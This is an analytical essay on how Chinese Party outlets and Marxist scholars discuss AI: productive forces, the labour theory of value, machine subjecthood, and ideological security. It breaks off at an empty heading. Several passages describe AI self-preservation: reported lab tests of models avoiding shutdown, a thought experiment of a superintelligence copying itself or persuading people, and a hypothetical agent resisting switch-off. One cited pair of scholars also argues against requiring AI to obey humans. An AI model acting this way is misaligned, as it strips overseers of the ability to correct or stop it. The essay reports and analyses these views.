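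According to the Chinese text in Xinhua's summary of the article, new quality productive forces come from revolutionary technical breakthroughs, new ways of allocating resources and deep industrial upgrading. Their basic content is a leap in labourers, instruments of labour, objects of labour and the way these combine. Their main sign is a large rise in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. (The official English has "subjects of labor" for the objects, which has nothing to do with subjecthood.)

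In this speech, Xi spoke about the digital economy, seeds, farm machinery and green energy but did not mention AI, leaving others to work out where it belonged. An unsigned Qiushi commentator article, *Deeply Understand and Accelerate the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*, praised him for explaining the concept systematically. In a 2024 essay, Yin Hejun, the science minister, repeated the "final cause" sentence without quotation marks.

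By July 2026 Xi was describing AI on its own as 新引擎 ("a new engine" or "the new engine") of world economic growth. On 9 October Xinhua released the Central Committee and State Council's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) ("Opinions on developing new quality productive forces"), which contains 19 measures. The tenth, on AI, covers upgrades to traditional industry, connected cars, phones, computers and humanoid robots, and ends with technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Another measure calls for AI to change how scientists do research.

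An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, explained the document to reporters. According to Southern Metropolis Daily (2026), the official called AI a "core support" for new quality productive forces but said that achieving technical breakthroughs and large-scale commercial use was a long and complex task. The official added that the document's principles were meant to correct blind investment and prevent a bubble.

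### How AI changes the three elements

Ding expects labourers to acquire new knowledge and skills so that they can handle advanced technology and do more creative work. Jian Xiaowen (2026) writes in an Economic Daily essay, *人工智能赋能高质量发展的逻辑与机理* ("How AI enables high-quality development"), that one person with intelligent tools can finish work that used to need a team. Jian heads the Party committee of Inner Mongolia's academy of social sciences.

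Yang Rudai worries more about labourers than either of them does. He cites a survey of nearly 130 Chinese entrepreneurs in which almost 70 per cent saw cutting costs and raising efficiency as AI's greatest value. If most companies use AI mainly to shed staff, he argues, they will end up in a price war and the country may get "jobless growth".

Jian gives the fullest argument about instruments. He starts from Marx's remark that economic epochs differ in how people produce and with what instruments, not in what they produce. He argues that AI is a new instrument because it takes over part of human perception, judgement and decision-making, so that machines rise from "physical executors" to "cognitive decision-makers". Generative AI has moved beyond the routine work that older automation replaced and into mental and even creative work. AI agents can also take over managerial tasks, he says,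 such as gathering information, assigning work and monitoring progress, which lets companies manage with fewer layers. Ding claims only that intelligent tools allow more precise control of production.

The new object of labour is data, which Ding describes as something people can process, analyse and use like a raw material. A raw material such as cotton is used up in production, but Jian points out that many users can copy the same data at falling cost. He also argues that data become productive only after computing power and algorithms have processed them, so companies that install the same model can get very different results. Yang Rudai thinks that AI which can see, move and handle physical objects will often raise productivity more directly than text generation does, but that many such projects in China are still demonstrations.

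Some essays on new quality productive forces barely discuss AI. Feng Jikang's *深刻理解和把握新质生产力的理论价值与实践要求* (2026) ("Understand the theoretical value and practical requirements of new quality productive forces"), published in People's Daily, adds science, data and knowledge to the three elements. Feng argues that the elements together form a whole with properties that none has alone. He mentions AI once in his main discussion of technology, alongside quantum information and biomanufacturing.

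### Size and timing

Most of these authors do not forecast how large AI's effect will be or when it will come. Yang Rudai says economists agree that AI helps productivity but disagree about the size and timing of the effect. The authors' figures mostly describe the present. Yang Rudai reports that output per worker in China grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, but he does not say how much of this was due to AI. The economist Yin Zhichao's 2026 article in Economic Daily, *智能经济新形态“新”向何方* ("What is new about the intelligent economy?"), puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025.

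Two less prominent essays are bolder. Pan Yigang, deputy head of Zhejiang province's planning institute, wrote *新质生产力需要什么样的“人”* (2026) ("What kind of people do new quality productive forces need?") for Zhejiang Daily. He predicts that machines will replace both mental and manual workers. His examples, ChatGPT and Sam Altman's idea of a basic income, come from the early years of chatbots, so the essay may be older than its November 2026 date. Gao Yingmai and Zhang Chao of an electronics industry research institute wrote *人工智能驱动下的新质生产力突破与挑战* (2026) ("AI-driven new quality productive forces: breakthroughs and challenges") for China Economic Times. It includes a forecast by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

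| Essay | Size of the effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Rudai, Qiushi | No estimate | No date; the delay depends on how fast companies adapt |
| Ding, Study Times | A "large" rise in total factor productivity, which is Xi's phrase | No date |
| Jian, Economic Daily | A "continuing" rise in total factor productivity | No date |
| Gao and Zhang, China Economic Times | 100 AI agents for every engineer, quoting Huang | "In future" |
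| Pan, Zhejiang Daily | Machines take over production entirely | Upheaval in tools and methods within ten years; full takeover in the "not distant" future |

Qiushi's editors made Yang Rudai's essay sound more certain when they shortened it. On 14 November the website ran the last third as *让人工智能技术潜力更好转化为生产率增长* (2026) ("Turn AI's technical potential into productivity growth") in 是说新语, the column that reissued Qing Yuan's warning 13 days later. The short version opens with Xi's line about the engine of growth and keeps the policy advice, but drops the passage on what economists dispute.

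### What the essays imply about capability

Authors who call AI a productive force can hold almost any view of how capable it will become. Yang Rudai treats it as a general-purpose technology (通用目的技术), the economists' term for an invention that spreads through most industries, such as electricity or the computer. He recalls the "productivity paradox" of the early computer and internet years, when technology advanced quickly but measured productivity hardly rose. He attributes this to delay, and thinks AI's benefits can stall at two points. A worker may finish a task faster while the company gains little because it has not yet reorganised its staff and processes. Companies may also improve while the economy as a whole does not, if local governments protect failing firms or households cannot afford the extra output.

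Yang Rudai writes that technical capability sets the upper limit of productivity growth, but he doesn't say where that limit is. He also expects AI's economic value to depend less and less on how fast capability improves, and more on how much of that capability turns into productivity. This is indirectly a forecast about capability, because someone who expected AI systems to reorganise companies by themselves soon would have less reason to hold this view.

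Gao and Zhang come closer to treating AI as a new kind of labourer. They write that its role is changing from auxiliary tool to agent, and that software engineers increasingly design and supervise while AI writes the code. They discuss this under the heading "new relations of production". In strict Marxist usage those relations connect people, so the heading gives AI a role that earlier machines did not have. In *Intelligent Enhancement Tools and the construction of New Production Relations* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that relations of production stay between humans if AI is mainly a tool, but are transformed if it is an agent. Gao and Zhang still leave people in charge of decisions, and they do not ask whether AI creates value.

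The clearest example of growth with no stated ceiling is in a Guangming Daily essay, *新质生产力：生产要素的聚合创新方向* (2026) ("New quality productive forces: combining and renewing the factors of production"). It describes three patterns of growth. Adding workers, tools and materials has an "additive effect". Using science to assist them has a "multiplier effect". When science takes the leading role, it has an "exponential effect" (指数效应), in which the rate of growth itself surges. But the essay gives no exponent, and AI is only one of its examples, together with crewed spaceflight and large aircraft, so "exponential" probably just means "very fast".

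Other authors make points that could support an argument for runaway growth, but they do not make the argument itself. Jian writes that AI shortens literature searches, simulation and coding, and so speeds up the path from basic research to industry. AI is also a product of research, so by the same reasoning it should speed up its own improvement, but Jian does not draw that conclusion. Yin calls the intelligent economy "self-evolving" (自进化), nearly the same word Qing Yuan uses for advanced agents, but he means that data, models and equipment will adjust to supply and demand without waiting for orders.

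*在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势* (2026) ("Clear away the fog and see where AI is heading") fits none of these descriptions. An account on the news portal Sina posted the essay in July without an author's name. It describes machines turning from passive tools into "active collaborating agents", directed by workers who become "super individuals". A few paragraphs later, it calls AI a production tool with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility. Both passages could describe an agent that plans and acts without being conscious. The essay therefore sets no limit on what AI can do, although it rules out a machine with a mind.

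### Does this language mean that the Party expects only useful tools?

The October 2026 Opinions are the best evidence that it does. The AI measure covers cars, phones, robots and factories. A separate measure on industries of the future lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. General AI is not on the list, probably not because the drafters avoided speculative technologies, since they included fusion.

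Use of the term "new quality productive forces" is weak evidence of what an author expects from AI, because authors use it whatever they believe. By early 2024, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics had devoted an issue of its theory study guide to Xi's remarks on the subject. An economist would have good reason to begin with Xi's definition whether they expected superintelligence in five years or only slightly better chatbots.

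In Marxist theory, an instrument of labour can have great historical importance. Marx counted the steam engine as one, and he associated the steam-mill with a society led by industrial capitalists. Chinese Marxists make claims on that scale about AI. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technical breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era"), Wang Xingfu (2025), a philosopher at Fudan, writes that AI is the "ether" of the present age. He takes the term from Marx, who compared a society's dominant form of production to an ether that determines the weight of everything in it. Zhang Jinming (2025) of Shandong University argues in an economics journal that new quality productive forces in the age of AI will help dissolve capitalist relations of production.

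Some authors describe AI as a tool and warn of its dangers in the same text. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), an essay for a Beijing reading club, calls AI "first of all" an advanced tool made by humans. Zhou then says that AI could escape control and threaten human safety, and describes laboratory tests in which models tried to avoid being shut down. Gao and Zhang, after pages on factories and data, call for measures against the large-scale misuse of "AI that surpasses humans" (超越人类的人工智能). Neither essay carries much authority, but both show that writers who treat AI as a productive force may also take very capable AI seriously.

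Writers can make large claims about how AI will change society without forecasting superintelligence or proposing policies that depend on those claims. In Economic Daily, Sun Guanglin and Xiao Yujie (2026) write that the intelligent economy will reconstruct human economic and social development in every respect. They then recommend data markets, better algorithms and a national computing network, which would be sensible even if AI improved very little.

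Authors' practical advice is a better guide to what they expect. Yang Rudai wants retraining for displaced workers, a cautious pace in labour-intensive industries, and research into taxes suited to new kinds of business. These proposals suit an economy in which AI removes many jobs but most people find others. Pan asks what people will do once machines take over production and how the social system will have to change, and he thinks there may not be much time to find out. The planning official who explained the Opinions spoke of expanding higher education and helping skilled people move between universities, institutes and companies. These measures make sense if China expects to need more experts, at least in the years the document covers.

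## Labour, value and whether a machine can be a subject

Marx held that only human labour creates value, but general AI might one day do nearly all the work. Marxist theorists therefore have to explain where the value of AI's output comes from, a question that the economists who call AI a productive force can leave open. Chinese scholars have argued about this mainly in academic journals published by state universities and research institutes, though the articles carry only their authors' authority. One of the main journals is Studies on Marxism (马克思主义研究), which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution.

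### What is at stake

The labour theory of value underpins Marx's claim that capitalists exploit workers. It holds that workers create all new value, so owners who keep part of it live off other people's labour. If machines also create value, their owners can argue that profit is what the machines produced.

Cheng Enfu (2001) wrote in *科学地认识和发展劳动价值论* ("Scientifically understand and develop the labour theory of value") that bourgeois economists and politicians all insist on overthrowing the labour theory of value, because only then can they dismantle the theoretical edifice of Marxism and the Communist Party. The article appeared in a finance university's journal a few months after Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, had called for deeper study of labour and value under socialism.

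Wang Shuixing (2021), of Jiangxi Normal University, applied the point to AI in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("AI examined through Marx's labour theory of value"), published in Studies on Marxism. Wang argues that anyone who accepts that AI can completely replace human labour has to give up the labour theory of value, and with it the foundation of classical Marxism. This is an odd way to approach a question about technology, since a Marxist could reject the possibility of full automation without examining the technology.

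AI also threatens the role Marx gave the working class in history. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has predicted that AI will turn workers into a "useless class", and people whom nobody needs to employ can't bring down capitalism by refusing to work. Jiang Hongqun (2018), in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗？* ("Will the proletariat become a useless class?"), calls this idea a new form of "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Jiang replies that the bourgeoisie will be the useless class of the future.

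### The arithmetic of surplus value

Marx distinguished a product's use value, meaning what it is good for, from its value, which depends on the labour time that society needs on average to produce it. The same hour of work has two sides. As concrete labour, such as weaving or programming, it makes a useful thing. As abstract labour, meaning human effort in general, it creates value. The value of a product has three parts:

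value = c + v + s

- c (constant capital) is the machinery and materials used up. Their value passes into the product without growing.
- v (variable capital) is wages.
- s (surplus value) is what workers add beyond the cost of their wages.

An employer pays for workers' ability to work, and the price is roughly what it takes to support them and their families. In a full day, workers produce more value than they are paid. If they have covered their wages by noon, the afternoon's work is surplus.

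In the examples below, each company invests 100, and any workers it employs produce surplus equal to their wages.

| Company | c | v | s | Value of output | Profit rate, s ÷ (c + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many workers | 60 | 40 | 40 | 140 | 40% |
| Few workers | 90 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 10% |
| No workers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Driving the remaining workers harder helps only up to a point. In the second company they add 20 of new value, including both wages and surplus. Even if they worked for nothing, surplus could not exceed 20 on machinery worth 90, a profit rate of about 22 per cent.

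The figures measure value, not the quantity of goods. The company without workers might make ten times as many shirts as the first company, with far less value in each. So automation need not make a society poorer, but by this arithmetic it removes the source of profit.

Yu Tianyu (2025), a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, sets out the resulting puzzle in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* ("Rethinking Marx's labour theory of value in the face of AI"), also in Studies on Marxism. A capitalist spends money on production and ends up with more money. If no human works in between, the increase might come from the sale, but then the buyer has paid more than the goods are worth, which breaks Marx's rule that equal values exchange for each other. Otherwise, AI must replace the worker and create the surplus. But a company's AI is part of its capital, so that would mean capital creates value, which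 Marx denied. It also can't be that capital now exploits AI, because capital would be exploiting part of itself.

### AI as stored-up labour

Yu and most of the other authors avoid the puzzle by denying that human labour has left production. They treat AI as constant capital. Engineers and workers create its value through their labour, and the AI transfers that value to its products gradually until the company scraps it. On this view, an AI system that costs 1,000 units and helps make a million products adds a thousandth of a unit to the value of each, however capable it is.

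*Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production?* (2024), a journal article on generative AI, concludes that AI is an "intelligent machine" and not an "intelligent person", and therefore produces use value, such as a picture or a report, but neither value nor surplus value. In *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx’s Labor Theory of Value*, Su and Qi (2026) defend the same position and treat the belief that machines create value as an illusion produced by capitalism.

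The argument does not easily explain why a worker can produce more value than he or she costs while a machine cannot. The difference looks obvious for a loom but not for general AI, which by definition could do whatever the worker does, including planning, inventing and correcting mistakes. A company could buy such a system for what it cost to make and get far more out of it, which is how Marx described hiring a worker.

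Wang Shuixing answers in Marx's own terms that when people exchange goods, they are really exchanging their labour, so value is a relation between human producers. A machine is no more a party to that relation than a horse is. This argument saves the theory, but if value means a relation between people, no discovery about AI could ever show that AI creates it. The theory then no longer helps anyone predict what AI will be able to do.

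### The people behind the machine

Wang Shuixing also makes an empirical argument, using a slogan common among Chinese AI engineers, 有多少人工，就有多少智能 ("there is as much intelligence as there is human labour"). Wang concludes that no truly unmanned factory exists, because even when the factory floor is empty, engineers fill the control room and the research centre. A self-driving car likewise needs people to develop and maintain it.

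In *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析* ("A Marxist political-economy analysis of intelligent production under capitalism"), Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu (2020) describe how such a factory works. Sensors send data from the machines to a digital copy of the plant, which they call a "virtual workshop". Workers can control the plant without having to enter it, by programming the copy, reading its data and repairing faults. In their example, a digitised Harley-Davidson production line cut the time from order to delivery from 21 days to six hours. The division of labour moves from the shop floor to the virtual workshop, where each worker again has a narrow task.

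*Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) of Fudan University, also includes "hidden" labour, which people do without making any physical product. Yu discusses users of online services, such as people scrolling through videos, whose activity supplies AI companies with free data. Yu concedes that these users do not fit well into Marx's scheme. Marx counted labour as productive if it served the growth of capital and was done for a wage, but nobody employs these users. Yu therefore calls for a new definition of productive labour.

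Engineers are easier to include, because Marx allowed an hour of complex labour to count as several hours of simple labour. But some Chinese writers have concluded from the importance of such work that knowledge itself creates value. Cheng Meng rejects this in *On the Commodification of Labor Power* (2026), published in a Wuhan University journal. Cheng writes that knowledge can become more important in production without becoming the source of value. A programmer's knowledge makes the product useful, but the product's value comes from the abstract labour of the programmer and everyone else in the "collective worker", Marx's term for all who contribute to a common product.

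Counting these people shows that some labour remains, but it may be too little to account for the value produced. Suppose that 1,000 engineers build a system that does the work of a million clerks. To create as much value as the clerks did, each engineer's hour would have to count as 1,000 clerks' hours. Marxists could choose that multiplier, but only because it gives the total they want. *人工智能时代“活劳动”减少与价值量增加矛盾吗？* ("Can living labour shrink while value grows?"), a 2024 journal article, calls the combination of less labour and more value temporary and isolated. It predicts that both will shrink in the long run, until value disappears under communism.

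The argument also rests on a forecast. Wang Shuixing expects AI to need engineers "for a fairly long time", and Yu thinks the basic question about general AI is whether its development will still depend on human labour. If AI took over AI research, it would displace engineers as well as clerks.

### Profits without workers

Yu argues that a company with no workers can still profit by capturing surplus that workers create elsewhere. The argument comes from the third volume of *Capital*, where Marx imagines a capitalist who employs nobody yet has as much interest in the exploitation of workers as any other capitalist.

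The mechanism is competition between investors. Suppose an economy consists of the first and last companies in the table above. Together they have invested 200, and the first company's workers have produced a surplus of 40. Investors move their money to where profits are higher until both companies earn the same 20 per cent return. Each then sells its output for 120. The automated company's goods contain only 100 of value and the other company's contain 140, so 20 has passed from the company with workers to the automated one.

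The transfer to each automated company shrinks as automation spreads. With nine automated companies and one that has workers, the same surplus of 40 is spread over investments of 1,000, so every company earns 4 per cent. When the last company automates, there is no surplus left to share and no company makes a profit.

*Transformation Logic between Individual Labor and Social Labor in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Li Songling (2024) of Hunan University, describes a different gain, among competitors in one industry. If most firms need ten hours to make a product and a firm with AI needs four, that firm can still sell the product at the value of ten hours' labour. Li thinks this extra surplus encourages companies to adopt AI, and recommends paying labour and capital according to what each contributes. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the labour theory of value, in which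 capital contributes no new value.

Zhao and Wang Jinqiu extend the idea to the world economy. Companies that control advanced technology squeeze their suppliers, who squeeze their workers. Congolese miners at the end of the chain dig minerals for electronics with hand tools and earn one to three dollars a day. The example shows that high technology can depend on badly paid manual work, but not that this work is the source of the technology companies' profits. A firm with patents and few competitors could charge high prices no matter who mined its cobalt.

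No company's accounts could count against the argument as a whole either, at least while people still work somewhere. When a labour-intensive firm makes money, the theory says its own workers created the surplus, and when an automated firm does, it credits workers at other firms.

### When nobody works: the "Fragment on Machines"

Yu extends the argument to a world where no human works. AI might then replace people as producers but not as consumers. Capital would be selling to itself without gain, and capitalism would collapse. Yu quotes Marx's remark that the abolition of all wage workers would be terrible for capital, because without wage labour it ceases to be capital. Wang Shuixing likewise asks who would buy the goods if machines don't buy anything and workers have no wages.

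Neither author shows that production would have to stop. Wages are only one way for customers to get money. Owners could keep trading goods such as yachts or data centres with one another, and a government could tax them and give everyone an income. But Marx's categories would no longer describe the economy.

Several of the papers cite in support the "Fragment on Machines", later readers' name for a passage in Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. Marx imagined industry so advanced that wealth depended mainly on the state of science, which he called the "general intellect", and very little on hours worked. Labour time would then no longer measure wealth, and production based on exchange value would break down.

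Chinese scholars use the passage for different purposes. Zhao and Wang Jinqiu take from it the idea of "valueless production". They argue that scientific knowledge enters production free, like air, and that each advance reduces the labour that creates value. Companies protect themselves with patents and by moving to places with cheap labour, which slows the technology down. Wang Shuixing is more hopeful and quotes Marx on the time that machines will free for art and science. Cheng Meng wants public ownership to free the general intellect from private companies. Wang Yaqi's *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* ("Building a new human–machine relationship on Marx's account of the machine system", 2026) starts from Marx's view of machinery as general intellect in material form, but adds that AI's intelligence brings its own dangers and uncertainties.

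*Labor Theory of Value in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses Marx's account of machinery to distinguish two forms of the labour theory of value, one that applies while people exchange the products of their labour and another that applies once they produce in common. It also treats free time as the measure of the wealth in machinery, because machinery embodies the vitality and creativity of people in their free time.

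The Fragment is risky evidence for defenders of the labour theory. If labour time stops measuring wealth while private companies still own the machines, the theory fails during the last stage of capitalism, when they most need it to explain profit. They can avoid this by placing the whole change after capitalism, but Marx presents it as something capitalism brings about.

A Marxist would welcome the conclusion that capitalism will collapse. Echoing Marx's line about the steam-mill, Wang Shuixing predicts that the "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism. But the argument is awkward for China, where private companies also hire workers and sell for profit. Yu says that the theory reveals general laws of commodity production that also apply to a socialist market economy, and Zhao and Wang Jinqiu accept that China must still rely on markets at its present stage. By their reasoning,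 the theory would apply to a Chinese company with no workers just as it does to an American one. Yu answers only that technology under socialism will liberate people and never push them aside. This is a claim about who ought to benefit, and it does not explain how people without wages would get an income.

### The case for letting AI create value

Unlike the others, Wang Tian'en and Jiao Chenghuan (2025) of Shanghai University argue that AI can create value. In *The Value Creation of Artificial Intelligence and Its Implication of Labor Value Theory*, published in a journal of East China Normal University, they argue that Marxists can accept this without abandoning Marx.

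Their argument begins with objectification (对象化), Marx's term for the way people put their abilities into the things they make. An ordinary machine contains the results of human creativity. For example, an inventor works out how to spin cotton, and the machine repeats the solution. General AI, in their account, contains creativity itself, so it can find solutions that nobody has given it. Because this creativity comes from humans, they count its products as an extension of human labour. The theory remains a labour theory, but it has to include labour that goes on inside a machine.

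Cheng Meng's distinction between usefulness and value is an objection to this. A system that invents a new drug has made something useful, but showing that it has created value in Marx's sense requires a further argument. Ownership raises a harder problem. If the creativity in a machine counts as past human labour that keeps producing, the proceeds under private ownership go to whoever bought the machine. Profit then looks like the fair reward of capital, the conclusion Cheng Enfu warned against in 2001.

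Yet Cheng Enfu had widened the labour theory of value. He rejected the idea that technology creates value apart from living labour, but he accepted that the owner of a private productive company creates value by managing it. This would have surprised many earlier Marxists, and it suited a country that was making room for private business. Marxists in China have thus changed their minds before about whose work creates value. Accepting that AI creates value would be a much larger change, because it would be the first time they included something other than a person.

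### Purposes, needs and practice

Whether AI can count as a labourer depends partly on whether it can be a subject, with purposes of its own. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that even the worst architect is superior to the best bee because he builds the structure in his head before he builds it in wax.

Yuan Wei of Sun Yat-sen University argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021) that AI is no architect. The paper appeared in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, an academic journal that covers the philosophy of science. Yuan starts from practice (实践), the Marxist term for the conscious, social activity through which people change the world and themselves. He says that practice requires a purpose, the ability to create something new and an awareness of what one is doing. In his view, AI has none of these because it follows instructions or runs an algorithm whose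 limits people have set. AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without knowing that it was playing Go.

Yuan also argues that AI, unlike even an animal, which has to eat, has no needs and therefore no standard of its own by which to reshape the world. He concludes that it is "machine 2.0" and can neither surpass people in every respect nor rule them. In his view the danger lies in how people use AI, which depends on the economic system. He predicts that AI will bring mass unemployment and perhaps catastrophic war under capitalism, but that its risks under socialism are small and controllable.

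To argue that equality between people and AI is absurd, Wang Shuixing also asks whether AI would marry, have children and go on holiday, demand higher wages, or join other AI systems in a revolution. But Wang says that an AI able to replace human labour entirely might well form an anti-human "consciousness", and that companies might not dare to use it. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's insistence that AI will always be a tool.

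Some of Yuan's premises are now dated, such as his descriptions of systems that pull replies from a store of phrases, or that learn one task and fail outside it. His argument from needs is less dated, because a more capable AI does not necessarily need anything. His argument about understanding relies on the "Chinese room", a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them or the questions, and Searle holds that a computer is in the same position.

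Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023) of Xiamen University reply to Searle in the same journal, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*. They say a robot should count as understanding words if it connects the words it hears with the objects it sees and with its own plans. They also defend functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between what a being senses and what it does. A mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of, and by the same reasoning a machine could feel pain. Many philosophers reject functionalism because it seems to leave out what pain feels like. But Wang Xiaoyang and Ma at least offer a test that a machine could pass, whereas Yuan's definition of practice nearly excludes machines from the start.

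Party outlets favour the word "tool". In July 2026 Qiushi published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping. Two days later Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity". Yuan makes a claim about what AI is, whereas the commentary's title calls for technology to remain a tool, which implies that it could become something else.

### Yang Qingfeng's break

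Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who thinks that agents would transform the relations of production, has published the most prominent dissent. His 2025 article *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Rethinking the continuity theory of AI") appeared in Social Sciences in China (中国社会科学), the flagship journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He criticises the belief that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are successively better versions of the same tool. Yang compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split apart.

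He sees a technical break when AI changes from a tool into an agent. His example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot. After training on robot data and material from the internet, it could work out which object might serve as a hammer. A philosophical break follows when such agents produce knowledge that doesn't come from human experience. The last break concerns human existence, because people would share the world with another kind of being.

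Because many scholars will not call general AI a subject unless it is conscious, Yang gives it only "quasi-subjecthood" (拟主体性), meaning that it functions like a subject in some respects. He thinks superintelligence might become a full subject. In a thought experiment, he imagines people trying to switch one off. He notes that nobody owes a broken tool an explanation, but a superintelligence might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or try to persuade people not to do it. He then suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God, which is a surprising claim to find in a leading state journal.

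Yang's conclusions go further than his evidence. A robot that picks a rock to use as a hammer has solved a new problem, but this doesn't show that it is conscious or that it has purposes beyond the task. Yang moves rather quickly from new abilities to "a degree of subjecthood", though he says his article is speculation about future possibilities.

### An agent that sets its own intermediate goals

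An example shows where these positions differ. Suppose a delivery company tells an AI agent to cut costs by a tenth. The agent decides by itself to write new routing software, renegotiate fuel contracts and rent more computing power. It also works out that it can't finish if someone switches it off, so it takes steps to keep running.

The labour theorists would hardly need to change their accounts. For Yu, the agent is still capital and passes on what it cost. But the claim that engineers and managers do the real work becomes weaker, because the agent now does much of the planning. The remaining human labour is choosing the final goal, checking the results and building the agent. Wang Tian'en and Jiao would see what they call "creativity itself" in the agent's plan.

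Yuan could reply that the company supplied the purpose and the agent only worked out the steps, which is a fair reason not to call it a subject. Still, the agent resembles Marx's architect more than his bee, since it has a plan before it acts. It resists being switched off because an agent that is off can't cut costs, not because it has needs or fears death. So even if everything Yuan says about needs is true, "AI cannot rule people" does not follow from "AI has no needs".

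The case supports Yang's claim that an agent differs from an ordinary tool, but it doesn't require treating the agent as a subject, as he goes on to do. People could lose control of the delivery agent whether or not it is conscious. A Party official can therefore worry about losing control of AI without abandoning Marxism, and accepting the Marxist argument that AI is only a tool gives the official no reason to feel safer.

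### Who expects human-level AI?

An author can defend the labour theory of value without having low expectations of AI. All the articles in the table appeared in academic journals, including *人工智能在消除脑、体劳动差别中的角色、作用及方法论启示* ("AI's part in ending the divide between mental and manual labour") by Wang Ke (2024), a Central Party School scholar.

| Author | Position on human-level or stronger AI |
|---|---|
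| Yuan Wei | AI cannot surpass people in every respect |
| Wang Ke | AI remains a production tool for the foreseeable future, but may create a "useless class" |
| Yu Tianyu | AI cannot fully replace people "at the present stage"; stronger AI is a hypothesis to reason from |
| Wang Shuixing | AI may take over all the work people do to survive, but can never equal a human being |
| Wang Tian'en and Jiao Chenghuan | General AI is developing and can create value |
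| Yang Qingfeng | Supposes general AI and superintelligence in order to ask what they would mean |
| Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun | Human-level AI is impossible, but superintelligence is coming |

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma argue that human-level AI is unattainable because nobody can draw a sharp line between human intelligence and a machine that matches it. They imagine a plague that forces people to move their brains into the bodies of dogs, after which the old ways of telling humans from dogs no longer work. Without a clear line, they say, the goal of human-level AI has no definite meaning. The problem does not arise for superintelligence, in their view, because it would be so far ahead of people that anyone could tell the difference.

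The argument is weak, as their own example of baldness shows. Bald men exist even though nobody can say how many hairs separate them from men who aren't bald. In the same way, an AI could do all the work that people do even if nobody could name the day it reached human level. The two authors still expect AI that exceeds human intelligence, warn that it could enslave or exterminate people, and recommend giving up the principle that AI must only ever obey humans, so it would be wrong to count them among Chinese sceptics of AGI.

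## Generative AI as a threat to official ideology

A chatbot can give a student an account of Chinese politics that the Party rejects without being a subject or reaching human level. This was the first danger Party commentators took up after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They treat it as a matter of ideological security (意识形态安全), the protection of Party doctrine from rival ideas.

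The concept of ideological security is older than ChatGPT. Tang Aijun (2022), deputy head of the Central Party School's institute for ideology, explained it in *论新时代意识形态安全* ("On ideological security in the new era"). He starts from China's National Security Law, which defines security as being relatively free from danger and able to stay that way. By this definition, the Party needs the public to accept its doctrine now and must be able to maintain that acceptance. Tang describes official and rival ideologies as competing for people's allegiance (认同竞争), and he lists new media, new technology and infiltration by hostile forces among the challenges. In *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook*, a Party School researcher accuses Western countries of exporting freedom and democracy to China in order to overthrow the Party. Readers with this outlook could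 easily see a popular American program that answers political questions as another such export.

### What the Party's journals and newspapers wrote

An early response in Study Times, an essay by Li Chunyan, was partly enthusiastic. Cai reported in the South China Morning Post article *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’* that Li expected AI-generated content to bring "profound changes" to international communication and urged propaganda officials to use tools like ChatGPT to guide discussion abroad. Li also wanted Chinese media to check such content more strictly because of its "value defects", in the newspaper's translation.

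On 11 June 2026, Hongqi Wengao ran three essays under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. The magazine's editors warned in their introduction about AI whose values are off target (价值失准). Yang Jianlei wrote the first essay, which the Sina account reposted in July without his name. He argues that people want AI to extend human abilities and "social will" (社会意志), and do not want a second kind of mind. He also maintains that AI has no values of its own. If so, any values in its answers must come from the people and texts that shaped it.

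Liu Weibing (2025) argues in *人工智能会生成意识形态吗？* ("Can AI generate ideology?"), published in Shandong University's journal, that AI has no consciousness but produces things that look like the work of a conscious mind. He attributes them to the "collective worker", the many people whose writing and programming went into the system. The output becomes ideology when owners use it for profit, when political rivals use it against each other, and when older ideologies enter it. Liu thinks readers are less likely to notice whose interests the text serves because it seems to come from a machine.

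*人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径* (2025) ("Risks in spreading mainstream ideology in the age of AI") lists five risks for official messages: they could go unheard (失声), become distorted (失真), be neglected (失落), lose credibility (失信) or stop working (失效). All five Chinese terms begin with 失 ("to lose"), as does the term for loss of control (失控), which the paper does not list.

### Foreign training data

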